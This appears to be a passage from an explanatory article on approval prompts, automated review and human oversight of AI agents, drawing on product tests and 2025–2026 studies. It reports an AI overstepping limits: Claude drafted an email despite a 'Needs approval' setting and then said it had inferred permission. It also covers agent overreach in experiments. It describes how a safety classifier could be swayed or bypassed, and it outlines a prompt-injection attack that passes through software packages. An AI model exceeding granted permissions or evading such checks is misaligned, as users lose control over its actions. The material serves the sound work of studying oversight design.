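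Four of the five asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked about every action that had a permission attached, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controls a remote browser and offered no permission settings for it. The agent accessed Gmail in that browser without asking, although it needed permission to access Gmail outside it.

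The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". When researchers selected "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, Claude created one without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request was marked as not requiring approval. Asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how the product works, but the log is stronger evidence, and the researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but users who wanted to be asked every time had no setting that ensured it and could only block the tool.

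Permissions could also be difficult to revoke. Once Claude Cowork had permission to delete files in a folder, new sessions started without it, but the old session kept it and could use it again if the user returned to that session. The researchers found no way to revoke the permission permanently inside the app.

Michael and Roesner compared these products with 21 proposals, mostly from academic papers, for letting users set an agent's permissions. Only three of the proposals rely on the user to judge each action as it comes up. Twelve try to reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by letting people write them in ordinary language or by having a model predict them. Eleven define permissions in a formal language, and twelve enforce them by fixed checks or the user's own decisions instead of a model's judgement. No proposal fully combines less work for the user, formal definitions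 and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The commercial agents did better at letting people change their minds, which only six of the proposals clearly allow.

### What the approval screen shows

In a larger survey, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed public documents on 21 agent products up to April 2026. Sixteen let people limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval while it works, and 14 let people write rules for it. The researchers also sorted the approval prompts by how much information they show.

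The products in the table below are coding agents or toolkits for developers, except for Manus, a general-purpose agent, and ChatGPT Actions, which let the chatbot call outside services. A diff shows the text before and after a change.

| What the person sees | Examples | What it allows them to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow this action?" with no context | ChatGPT Actions, Manus by default | Almost nothing |
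| The raw command or tool call | Claude Code by default | The action, if they can read the command |
| The command and an explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI, when the agent asks for wider access | Why the action might be risky |
| A diff | Claude Code for file edits, Devin for finished code | Exactly which text changes |
| A plan | Devin, before work starts | The approach, but few details |
| A summary that opens to show more | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | As much detail as they choose to open |

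Products show the most detail when they ask people to approve a file edit, which appears as a diff, or a whole plan. Most approval prompts are for single commands, and these usually show only the command on one line. People therefore tend to get the least help with the requests that Wang and colleagues consider the most common.

Part of the reason is technical. A program can work out the result of a file edit before making it, so it can show the old and new text side by side. The effect of a command may depend on files and servers that the program has not examined, so a reliable preview would require running the command somewhere safe first. Calendar changes are more like file edits. The program already has the old and new times, so a mail application could easily show both instead of asking only "Allow calendar update?"

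The survey counts product features, so it cannot show what share of the prompts on a typical day are raw commands, or whether people who see a diff catch more errors.

### Ways of asking less often

Products most often reduce prompts by remembering a user's answer. A user who chooses "always allow" creates a standing rule for that kind of action. Some products also grant permissions for a whole session. Wang and colleagues point out that each of these approvals expands what the agent can do, and that people rarely restrict it again.

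A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Actions within those limits run without approval, and only actions that go beyond them prompt the user. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Sandboxing works well for running tests on a copy of some code, but it helps less with an assistant that sends invitations, because every invitation has to leave the sandbox.

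When users approve a whole plan, they make one decision instead of many small ones. Devin, a coding agent, presents a plan before it starts and the finished code changes at the end, so the user has two main chances to step in. A plan is easier to read than a series of commands, but it may leave out the detail that makes an action harmful. For example, a user might approve "tidy up next week's calendar" without realising that the agent would cancel a meeting with a client.

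Some researchers propose systems that learn from users' past answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes one, Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. Another, AutoPermissions, predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy, according to Wang and colleagues. But if users have been approving everything out of habit, a system that learns to predict their decisions will approve everything too, including bad changes.

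Products could also ask only about risky actions. Wang and colleagues single out RTBAS, a research system that stopped every targeted attack in its authors' tests while losing only 2% of its usefulness. They say no product they surveyed had adopted it. GitHub Issues does something similar for small changes, but sorts them by confidence instead of risk.

When Michael and Roesner tested Codex, automated review was off by default, and turning it on applied it to every tool in the session. Anthropic has since moved in the opposite direction with Claude Code.

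### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file edit and command unless they had set other rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automated review as a middle option between answering every prompt and turning prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works.

Most actions never reach the reviewing model. Auto mode allows tools that only read or search to run without review, along with actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. It ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any program, because the riskiest commands would then skip review. It also allows file edits inside the project folder, because developers can usually inspect and reverse them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of their code.

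Everything else goes to a classifier, a model whose only task is to allow or block the action. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking. If that decision is to block, the classifier examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second decision is final. Most actions pass the quick check and skip the slower one.

The classifier compares the action with what the user asked for. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name from a list and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the job might belong to someone else. The same problem arises in the mail application when it is unclear which dinner the client means.

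The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent if something looks like an attempt to redirect it. Without the results, the classifier cannot distinguish between an agent that looked up the right job and one that guessed it.

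When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue, or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If nobody is there to ask, as in an automated run, the program stops.

### Error rates and rollout

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

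The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the slower check removed most of the needless blocks but let more overreaching actions through. With both checks, the classifier has a catch rate d of about 0.83 and a wrongful rejection rate f of about 0.004, in the terms of the rule for small writes, and it takes almost none of the user's time. A wrongful rejection also does little harm, since the agent usually finds another way.

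The 17% is a rough figure, based on about nine misses among 52 actions. Even if those actions were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. But Anthropic collected them from cases in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on those.

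In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work does not necessarily include permission to overwrite its history. Automated permission systems tested on the AmPermBench benchmark also missed some actions that went too far when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

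Anthropic said in March that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. By August, Anthropic was recommending the mode much more widely, partly because it had blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did in a comparison covered in a later section. Anthropic had also changed the classifier since the March figures so that, for example, it checks whether code is going to a public or private destination and never approves sending secrets outside.

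According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began using auto mode by default on 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to turn it on, though Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

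This weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that no deployed system trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. They also found no product that checked an agent's actions against the user's original request, but such checks are much of what auto mode's classifier does. People still write the rules and take over after repeated blocks, but no one reviews the actions the classifier allows before they run.

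The October change also brings automated review to people who use Claude for tasks other than programming. Anthropic's published tests cover Claude Code, where many mistakes stay inside a project folder and developers can reverse them. The tests include no error rate for calendar invitations or emails to clients.

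## Review screens for accepting many proposals at once

Suppose the mail application is new and works through 200 old messages. It proposes one tag for each: "Newsletter" for 120, "Clients" for 50 and "Invoices" for 30. Eight of the tags are wrong. Five mark a client's monthly update as a newsletter, because the client sends it through a mailing service. Two mark a supplier as a client, and one marks a quote as an invoice.

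If eight of 200 proposed tags are wrong and each takes ten seconds to fix later, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors saves 64 seconds. Asking about each tag separately, at two seconds per question, would take 400 seconds. An "accept all" button takes one second but leaves all eight errors in place. For ordinary tags, a review screen therefore saves time only if the whole review takes about a minute or less. A longer review can be worthwhile if some wrong tags do more harm, for example because the user has a rule that forwards every message tagged "Invoices" to an outside bookkeeper.

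### What each row shows

Grouping proposals by tag lets the user check every row in a group against the same question. Under "Newsletter", a client's name stands out among the shops and airlines. Grouping by sender within each tag also combines the five monthly updates, which come from one address, into a single row that the user can correct once. But one careless decision then covers all five messages, and a long run of similar rows is the kind of repetition that leads to habituation.

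*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines a related task, updating the notes that an AI system keeps about a user or project when a new fact conflicts with old ones. The first prototype put the notes on movable cards. Pilot users became absorbed in sorting the cards and said they would prefer an ordinary list. This is some evidence for using a list, but not for any particular way of grouping the items.

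The review screen can show the old and new values beside the passage the proposal is based on. For an email tag, the row could show "no tag → Newsletter", the sender, the subject and the line "You are receiving this because you subscribed". This should make each check faster, because the user doesn't have to open the message. However, the passage the model chooses can mislead, since an update from a client may contain the same subscription line, so the row should always show the sender and subject.

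Vaithilingam and colleagues' later prototype showed proposed rewrites with the old text struck out, marked conflicting notes in red or pink, and explained the conflict when the user pointed at a marked note. Twelve people used both the prototype and ChatGPT's Canvas, an editor in which the chatbot rewrites a document, to work three new facts into a list of 30 notes. They made an average of 5.83 edits per task with the prototype and 3.5 with Canvas, and took 5 minutes 41 seconds with the prototype and 4 minutes 7 seconds with Canvas. They did not report a significantly higher workload with the prototype. All but one relied heavily on the explanations to understand conflicts, and one said that an explanation had made them reconsider a part they would have ignored. The extra edits show that people were more involved, but the study did not measure whether their lists were better, because the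 researchers counted a task as a success if the person finished in time.

Showing a quotation from the email is also safer than showing the model's own argument for the tag, because people can adopt that argument without checking it, as some students did in an experiment described later.

The order of the rows matters if the user stops before the end. If the application can estimate expected loss, which is the chance that a proposal is wrong multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, sorting by it is better than sorting by either factor alone. For example, a "Newsletter" tag with a 40% chance of being wrong wastes four seconds on average if each mistake takes up ten seconds of the user's time. An "Invoices" tag with a 3% chance of being wrong wastes 108 seconds on average if a mistaken forward takes up an hour, so it should appear above the "Newsletter" tag even though it is less likely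 to be wrong.

When a screen marks the risky rows, people may skip the others. In the main study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, five of the twelve people skipped parts of the list that the prototype had not flagged. Pilot users had seen a missed conflict as catastrophic and a false alarm as something they could dismiss at a glance, so the researchers made the detector flag more. On their benchmark, it then found 1.6 times as many of the true conflicts as a simpler method that gave the model the whole list at once, but a smaller share of its flags were right. Four people in the main study started by skimming the flags to clear the false alarms, which is easy with 30 notes. But if a tag screen flagged 100 of 200 rows, the user would have little reason to take a flag seriously.

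### Accepting, holding back and undoing

Whether the boxes start ticked decides what happens to rows nobody reads. A user who presses "accept" without looking gets 192 right tags and eight wrong ones if every box starts ticked, and no tags if every box starts empty. With 96% of the tags right, most people given empty boxes would want a "select all" button, which restores the first arrangement with an extra click. A reasonable compromise is to tick only the low-stakes, reversible rows. This argument rests on reasoning about consequences, not on experimental findings. Experience with students who had to choose "accept" or "reject" for every item, with no default, suggests that empty boxes alone would not make people read.

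Accepting one group at a time limits how many messages a hasty decision can affect. The user might accept all 120 newsletters after a glance and then go through the 50 clients individually. The application can also pause before each group and show what the decision covers, such as "Tag 50 messages from 14 senders as Clients". The case for accepting by group is again mostly common sense. A group helps only if its members are alike, and messages grouped under a heading such as "High confidence" share nothing the user can check.

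Any button that accepts everything should exclude the 30 invoice tags, because accepting them sends mail to the bookkeeper, which can't be undone. The application has to identify these tags by checking what each one would trigger, since the proposals look exactly like the other 170. Confirming the 30 tags one by one, at five seconds each, takes two and a half minutes. If that is too long, the application could apply the tags but pause the forwarding rule until the user has reviewed them.

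Editing in place lets the user change "Newsletter" to "Clients" in the row instead of rejecting the proposal and tagging the message by hand. In the study of stored notes, participants did use such controls, making an average of 2.93 changes per task to individual notes with the prototype. They made 0.28 with Canvas, where most of them told the chatbot to rewrite the whole list. These averages don't measure whether the changes were correct. After a correction, the application could also offer the same change for similar rows, such as the client's four other updates. This would be a new proposal, so the user should see which messages it covers.

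Before it writes anything, the program stores the old value of every message under one batch number, so that the user can later reverse the whole batch, one group or one message. The undo should leave alone any tag the user has since changed by hand. In eight cases with Canvas, the chatbot replaced or heavily changed the document, and Vaithilingam and colleagues told participants to go back to an earlier version. One participant found this more cumbersome than rejecting a change in its own line. Undo also helps only after someone notices the problem, and the five misfiled client updates could sit among the newsletters for months.

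### Asking for a reason

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) compared three ways of deciding on a batch of suggestions. Students in a data science course at a US university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each draft. The researchers had instructed it to make four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third drew a wrong conclusion from possible results, and the last proposed a structure that did not suit a proposal. Of 152 suggestions checked, 147 were as intended.

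Every student saw all eight suggestions at once, in the same mixed order, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. The first group could accept all, reject all or accept some. The second had to accept or reject each suggestion individually, and the third also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| How students decided | Students | Accepted all eight | Acceptance of flawed suggestions | Acceptance of sound suggestions |
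|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all, reject all or some | 62 | 32.3% | No usable data | No usable data |
| Each suggestion separately | 65 | 30.8% | 65% | 81% |
| Each separately, with a reason | 64 | 15.6% | 41% | 86% |

The gaps in the first row come from a configuration error. Students who chose "accept some" then saw a screen that let them select at most one suggestion. Their first choice still counts because they made it before reaching the faulty screen, but it is unknown which suggestions they would have selected there. The experiment therefore can't show whether an "accept all" button leads people to accept more flawed suggestions than separate decisions do.

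The study does show that people who decide on each proposal separately may still accept them all. Almost a third of the students clicked "accept" eight times in a row. They took a median of 53 seconds over the whole list, compared with about two minutes for the rest of their group. Tao and colleagues conclude that adding clicks doesn't necessarily add thought. With about 60 students in each group, though, the groups' true rates of accepting everything could differ by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

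Asking for reasons had a clearer effect. The evidence that it reduced wholesale acceptance is borderline (p = 0.068 against separate decisions and 0.050 against the first group), but the evidence that it reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions is much stronger. Students accepted 41% of flawed suggestions, down from 65%, which raised the catch rate from 35% to 59%, and the improvement appeared for all four kinds of flaw. They also accepted slightly more of the good suggestions, though that difference could easily be chance.

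Many of the reasons were shallow. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often wrote something like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others repeated the benefits the suggestion had promised, such as better flow. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the reason "Not really necessary". Most students who rejected the wrong conclusion identified its error, but the invented theory was harder to recognize as false. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned a factual problem, while 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and would presumably have rejected a real theory for the same reason.

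Writing a reason may have worked as much by slowing students down, or by hinting that some suggestions were bad, as by making them explain themselves. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these effects, but they point out that a mere hint should also have made students more suspicious of sound suggestions, which did not happen. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally meet, so only the differences between the groups are informative about other settings. The work was ungraded, and the researchers did not assess whether the revised proposals were better.

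Writing reasons takes time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time per suggestion rose from about 15 to 37 seconds. At that pace, 200 tags would take two hours. A tag is quicker to judge than advice on an essay, but nobody will write 200 reasons to catch eight wrong labels. If the extra 22 seconds raised the catch rate by the same 24 points with 4% of proposals wrong, they would be worth spending only where a mistake wastes more than about 38 minutes. That might justify one question about the invoices ("Why should the bookkeeper receive these?") but not about newsletters. The experiment did not test whether a single reason for a whole group would have the same effect. A later section covers other ways of prompting deliberate thought.

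### What a sample can justify

A user who doesn't want to read 200 rows might check 20 at random. To find the chance that all eight errors escape, place the wrong tags one at a time. The first falls among the 180 unchecked rows with probability 180/200, the second with probability 179/199, and so on:

(180/200) · (179/199) · … · (173/193) ≈ 0.42.

About 42% of the time, the 20 tags the user sees are all correct. The user has to check 62 tags for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

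| Tags checked at random | Chance of seeing an error | Errors found on average | Chance of finding all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 0.8 | Almost zero |
| 62 | 95% | 2.5 | 0.006% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 4 | 0.3% |
| 199 | 100% | Nearly 8 | 96% |

These figures assume that the user recognises every wrong tag in the sample. If the user catches only 80% of them, the chance of finding none in a sample of 20 is about 51%, and the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 62 falls from 95% to 90%.

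Checking a random sample can justify a decision about the whole batch. If 62 random tags contain no errors, the user has fairly good grounds for thinking the batch contains fewer than eight, because a batch with eight or more would produce that result less than 5% of the time. By the same standard, a random sample of 20 tags with no errors rules out only 27 or more errors in the batch, so one tag in eight could still be wrong.

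The user also has to decide how many errors to allow in the sample. If they accept the batch only when all 62 tags are right, a batch with eight errors passes about 5% of the time. A batch with two errors passes only 48% of the time, so the user would often refuse 198 good tags because of two bad ones. Allowing one error in the sample raises the pass rate to about 90% for the two-error batch, but also to 23% for the eight-error batch. No limit avoids both mistakes, and the right one depends on how much harm a wrong tag does compared with the work of going through a refused batch.

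Checking a sample doesn't find the errors in the rows outside it. After the user checks 62 tags and corrects the errors among them, an average of five or six errors remain. A clean sample of the invoices would show that mistakes are uncommon, which was probably true anyway. It can't replace reading each row, because a single mistake sends a document to the wrong person.

Sampling makes more sense for larger batches, because the number of checks needed depends mainly on the error rate rather than the batch size. If 4% of tags are wrong, a reviewer needs to check 62 tags in a batch of 200, or 73 in a batch of 2,000, for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The 62 checks take about two minutes, which is longer than fixing all eight errors afterwards. The 73 checks take about two and a half minutes, while fixing the 80 errors would take more than 13 minutes.

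Grouping messages can also make a sample more useful. Suppose the 200 messages came from ten senders, 20 from each, and all eight errors were in one sender's messages. Checking three messages from each sender would miss all the errors about 19% of the time, compared with 27% for 30 checks spread at random. After finding the first wrong tag, the user would also know which group to open. If the errors were scattered over eight senders, the two methods would do about equally well.

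### Choosing which proposals a person sees

If the application can predict which proposals are likely to be wrong, a reviewer who checks those first should find more errors than one who checks the same number at random.

*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on changes proposed by people. On Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, users with a low reputation score can suggest edits to other people's posts but can't make them directly. Two approvals from reviewers normally apply an edit, and two rejections discard it. The researchers collected 3,888,805 suggestions made up to May 2023, of which reviewers had accepted 84.33%. They trained a model on 100,000 edits from 2011 to 2022, using 35 facts about the post, the change and the contributor, and used it to estimate the risk of rejection for 20,236 edits from early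 2023.

The table shows the results of sending a reviewer only the edits above a certain risk. The last three columns apply the same rates to the 200 tags. They are only an illustration, because a language model's tags have different faults from the edits, and the share of tags that are wrong (4%) is smaller than the share of edits that reviewers rejected.

| Risk threshold | Edits sent for review | Rejected edits among them | Tags to check | Wrong tags found | Found by the same number of random checks |
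|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 83.5% | 95.5% | 167 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.40 | 52.3% | 80.8% | 105 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.60 | 30.3% | 63.2% | 61 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 14.6% | 41.7% | 29 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Ranking roughly doubles the number of errors found in 61 checks, but three of the eight errors are still missed. To catch nearly all of them, a user would still have to read most of the list.

The model learned to predict whether reviewers would reject an edit, which is different from whether the edit does harm. Shanto and colleagues examined 690 rejected edits and found that 52.6% made changes too slight to be worthwhile, such as adjusting the formatting. Only 25.5% did damage, for instance by breaking code or adding spam. A model that catches 80.8% of rejected edits might therefore catch a higher or lower share of the damaging ones. Similarly, if a mailbox user often changed "Clients" to "Customers"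 as a matter of taste, the application would learn to flag wording the user dislikes and might get no better at spotting a quote among the invoices.

Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, worked out a general rule for the same choice. They consider a stream of model answers and an "editor", either a person or a stronger system, who can confirm or change each answer at some cost. The aim is to have as few answers needing a change as possible among those the editor skips. There are two constraints: a budget for the editor's time, and a limit on the share of reviewed answers that turn out to need no change. They prove that the best policy sends an answer to the editor when

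η > α + βc,

where η is the probability that the editor would change it and c is the cost of checking it. The base threshold α rises when needless checks have to be rare. The factor β puts a price on the editor's time, and is zero if the budget is large enough not to matter. With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.01 per second for β, a tag that takes two seconds to check goes to the user above a 7% chance of error. A tag on a long thread that takes 20 seconds to read goes only above 25%.

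The formula treats every missed change as equally bad, so it would rank a doubtful newsletter above a slightly less doubtful invoice. For a review screen, the designer should weight η by how much harm the mistake would do. When errors are rare, the share of skipped items that are wrong can mislead as a measure of success. If the application skipped all 200 tags, only 4% of them would be wrong, but the catch rate would be zero.

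In practice nobody knows η, so Mirrokni and colleagues built a method that learns it from the editor's answers. On four sets of reasoning and factual questions, with Llama-3.3-70B as the main model, the method balanced the amount of checking against errors better than a language model that chose the items directly. The test used labels that were already known, so it involved no tired or inattentive reviewers. The method stays within the budget in every round and keeps needless checks near their limit over time. It can't guarantee a similar limit on missed errors, because nobody checks the items it skips.

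Showing someone a proposal takes up their time even if another person makes the decision. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials run at Meta in late 2024. When an engineer commented on a colleague's code, GPT-4o drafted a change to address the comment, and the code's author could accept or ignore the draft. In the first trial, reviewers saw these drafts too. Code spent 5.5% longer in review than without the drafts, and reviewers spent more time looking at it (the paper gives both 5.5% and 6.7%). Engineers said they felt obliged to read and vet the drafts before approving the code.

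In the second trial, Meta collapsed the drafts on the reviewers' screens and left them open for the authors. The slowdown disappeared, and authors still applied a draft for 10.5% of the comments that called for a change, compared with 10.7% before. The trials measured time and acceptance but not faults in the code, so they can't show whether reviewers had caught any through their extra reading.

Collapsing worked at Meta because the author still looked at each draft. A mailbox usually has only one reader, so if the application collapses the 120 newsletters and the user accepts them unopened, no one has checked them. The result is much the same as if the application had applied the tags without asking. That may be the right choice for newsletters, but the designer should make it deliberately and offer undo, instead of counting the click as a review.

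### When the model is confident and wrong

Sorting by confidence makes errors harder to find when the model is confident in them. The client's monthly update comes through a mailing service, has a subscription line at the bottom and otherwise resembles a newsletter, so the model may give all five updates a confidence of 98%. The supplier and the quote get lower confidence and go to the top of the list. A user who checks the 50 least certain rows finds three errors and stops. The five updates are at the bottom, where the user is less likely to find them than if the list were in random order.

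The objection holds for the model's own confidence, but an application has other information. In the Stack Overflow data, the feature that best separated accepted from rejected edits was the share of the contributor's earlier suggestions that reviewers had accepted. It averaged 0.72 for accepted edits and 0.50 for rejected ones. A mail application could keep a similar record for each sender and tag. After the user corrects one of the client's updates, the client's other updates should move to the top, whatever the model's confidence. On a separate set of 500 edits, the model built on such features caught 78% of the rejected ones at the 0.40 threshold. Three language models given no training examples (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B) caught between 24% and 31%. All three are now old, and newer models may judge edits better, but the result is a reason not to let a model's unaided opinion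 decide what people see.

A record helps only after someone has found the first mistake. Holding back changes that would do harm if wrong works before then, because it depends on what the change would do. The user sees the quote among the invoices even if the model's confidence in it is high. For the updates, which cause no immediate harm and have no record yet, the application has to show the user some rows it classifies as safe. Otherwise it gets feedback only on low-confidence proposals, and regular errors in one kind of high-confidence proposal go undetected.

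Checking a few rows at random can break that cycle, though not quickly. If the five updates are among 150 rows that the application would skip, a random 20 of those rows include at least one update 52% of the time. Over five similar batches, the chance of catching at least one rises to 97%, assuming that the user recognises the error on sight. People are worse at recognising errors when errors are rare, for reasons covered later. Mixing the random rows with the flagged ones, without labelling either, may help, since people tend to pass over whatever a screen presents as safe.

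## Experiments on people approving the actions of AI agents

In several 2026 experiments, researchers planted bad actions among those of AI agents, and people caught between 13.6% and about 60% of the planted actions. In the earlier calendar example, a question prevents an average loss of 24 seconds at the lower catch rate and 107 seconds at the higher one.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

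The lowest figure comes from a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced Claude Code's new default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

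The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The counts for the other two combinations follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
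| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. If testers and auto mode had made mistakes independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused 6, so the commands that auto mode missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch, perhaps because they looked more ordinary. An application that asks a person only about actions that a model flags as doubtful would miss these commands too, because the model did not flag them.

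With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The experiment's design is a larger source of doubt, because the testers had nothing of their own at stake. Some may have read the command and approved it because they thought a test environment was disposable, and they are counted together with people who never read it. A developer with a week of unsaved work might check more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and these testers still approved six commands in seven.

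Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they had refused 5% of all prompts at random, about 53 of the 143 refusals would have been due to chance, and the testers would have recognised danger even less often.

The test also covers only one kind of error, a planted command unrelated to the work around it, whereas an agent's real mistakes usually arise from the task itself. This probably favoured auto mode. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its March test came from misreading a request as permission, and an unrelated command gives the model little to misread. The 89% is therefore better evidence about commands that are plainly out of place than about mistakes made within a task, such as moving a dinner to the wrong evening.

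### Tired testers or different testers

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session, but only about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to catch. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, although each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people at different times.

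Anthropic's two figures could arise even if no tester became less attentive. If careful testers always refuse 25% of dangerous commands and hurried ones always refuse 5%, a group that meets the command early and is 60% careful refuses 17%. If only hurried testers get through 50 prompts, the late group refuses 5%. Quick approval could produce this pattern by itself, because people who read every prompt get through fewer in an hour. Some careful testers would probably get that far too, but as long as hurried ones were overrepresented, the decline would still look steeper than it was for any one person.

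Placing the planted command at random and keeping every tester going until it appeared would rule this out, because the early and late groups would then differ only by chance. Anthropic says only that the swap came partway through each session. Anthropic could also compare early and late commands among testers who all went on past 50 prompts.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people over time as they repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience. No errors had been planted in the code, so the rise doesn't show how many errors they missed.

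Even a decline within each person might not be caused by fatigue. The tester could have become habituated, or could have correctly learned that after 50 harmless prompts the next one is probably harmless too. Rest should help a tired reviewer, and a prompt that looks different should help a habituated one, but neither gives much reason for care to someone who has correctly noticed that danger is rare.

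### A company testing its own replacement

Anthropic had an interest in the result. In the same announcement, it promotes auto mode as a way to let Claude work longer without interruption and says that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more finished code changes. An outside vendor ran the sessions and recorded the answers, which removes some sources of bias, but Anthropic chose what to compare and reported the outcome.

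Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, responded the next day. He accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, and wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real". He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

Willison asked for more independent confirmation, mainly of another claim in the announcement, that none of 720 prompt injection attacks on Claude Code succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to carry out the attacks, which consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If each scenario is counted once, zero successes in 72 is still compatible with attacks of this kind working up to about 4% of the time.

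Willison described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. A software package comes with instructions to use a second package to download "model files" before running the tests, and the second package steals data. Each step looks like routine preparation. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *Measuring the Permission Gate* as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They had already tested an earlier version on AmPermBench, the benchmark mentioned above, where automated review missed some overreach. Its 128 prompts make the user's aim clear but leave open how far the agent may go or how risky the action is. Clearly dangerous commands would not test how auto mode handles that ambiguity. The researchers evaluated only the software, so the comparison with human reviewers still rests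 on Anthropic's own study.

### Everyday actions in plain words

Ting Yan studied approvals closer to those in the mail application. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day. It sorted their mail and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. They earned $10 for a session that averaged about 11 minutes.

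The assistant proposed 18 actions, each in a plain sentence such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35". Eleven were part of what the user had asked for. The other seven were overreach, but Yan wrote several of them to look helpful. One of these was to read the user's bank transactions to plan a travel budget.

Participants worked under one of three arrangements. The first group allowed or denied every action. The second group decided only on actions that a model had not already cleared as safe. Yan had run this model, Claude Sonnet 5, beforehand. It cleared eight actions and left ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules for four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant should act without asking, ask first or never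 do it. Actions outside these categories ran without a question.

| How people decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Only what the model passed on | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| By their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who decided on every action also allowed 94.1% of the requested ones, so they were telling requested actions apart from unrequested ones and not just refusing a lot.

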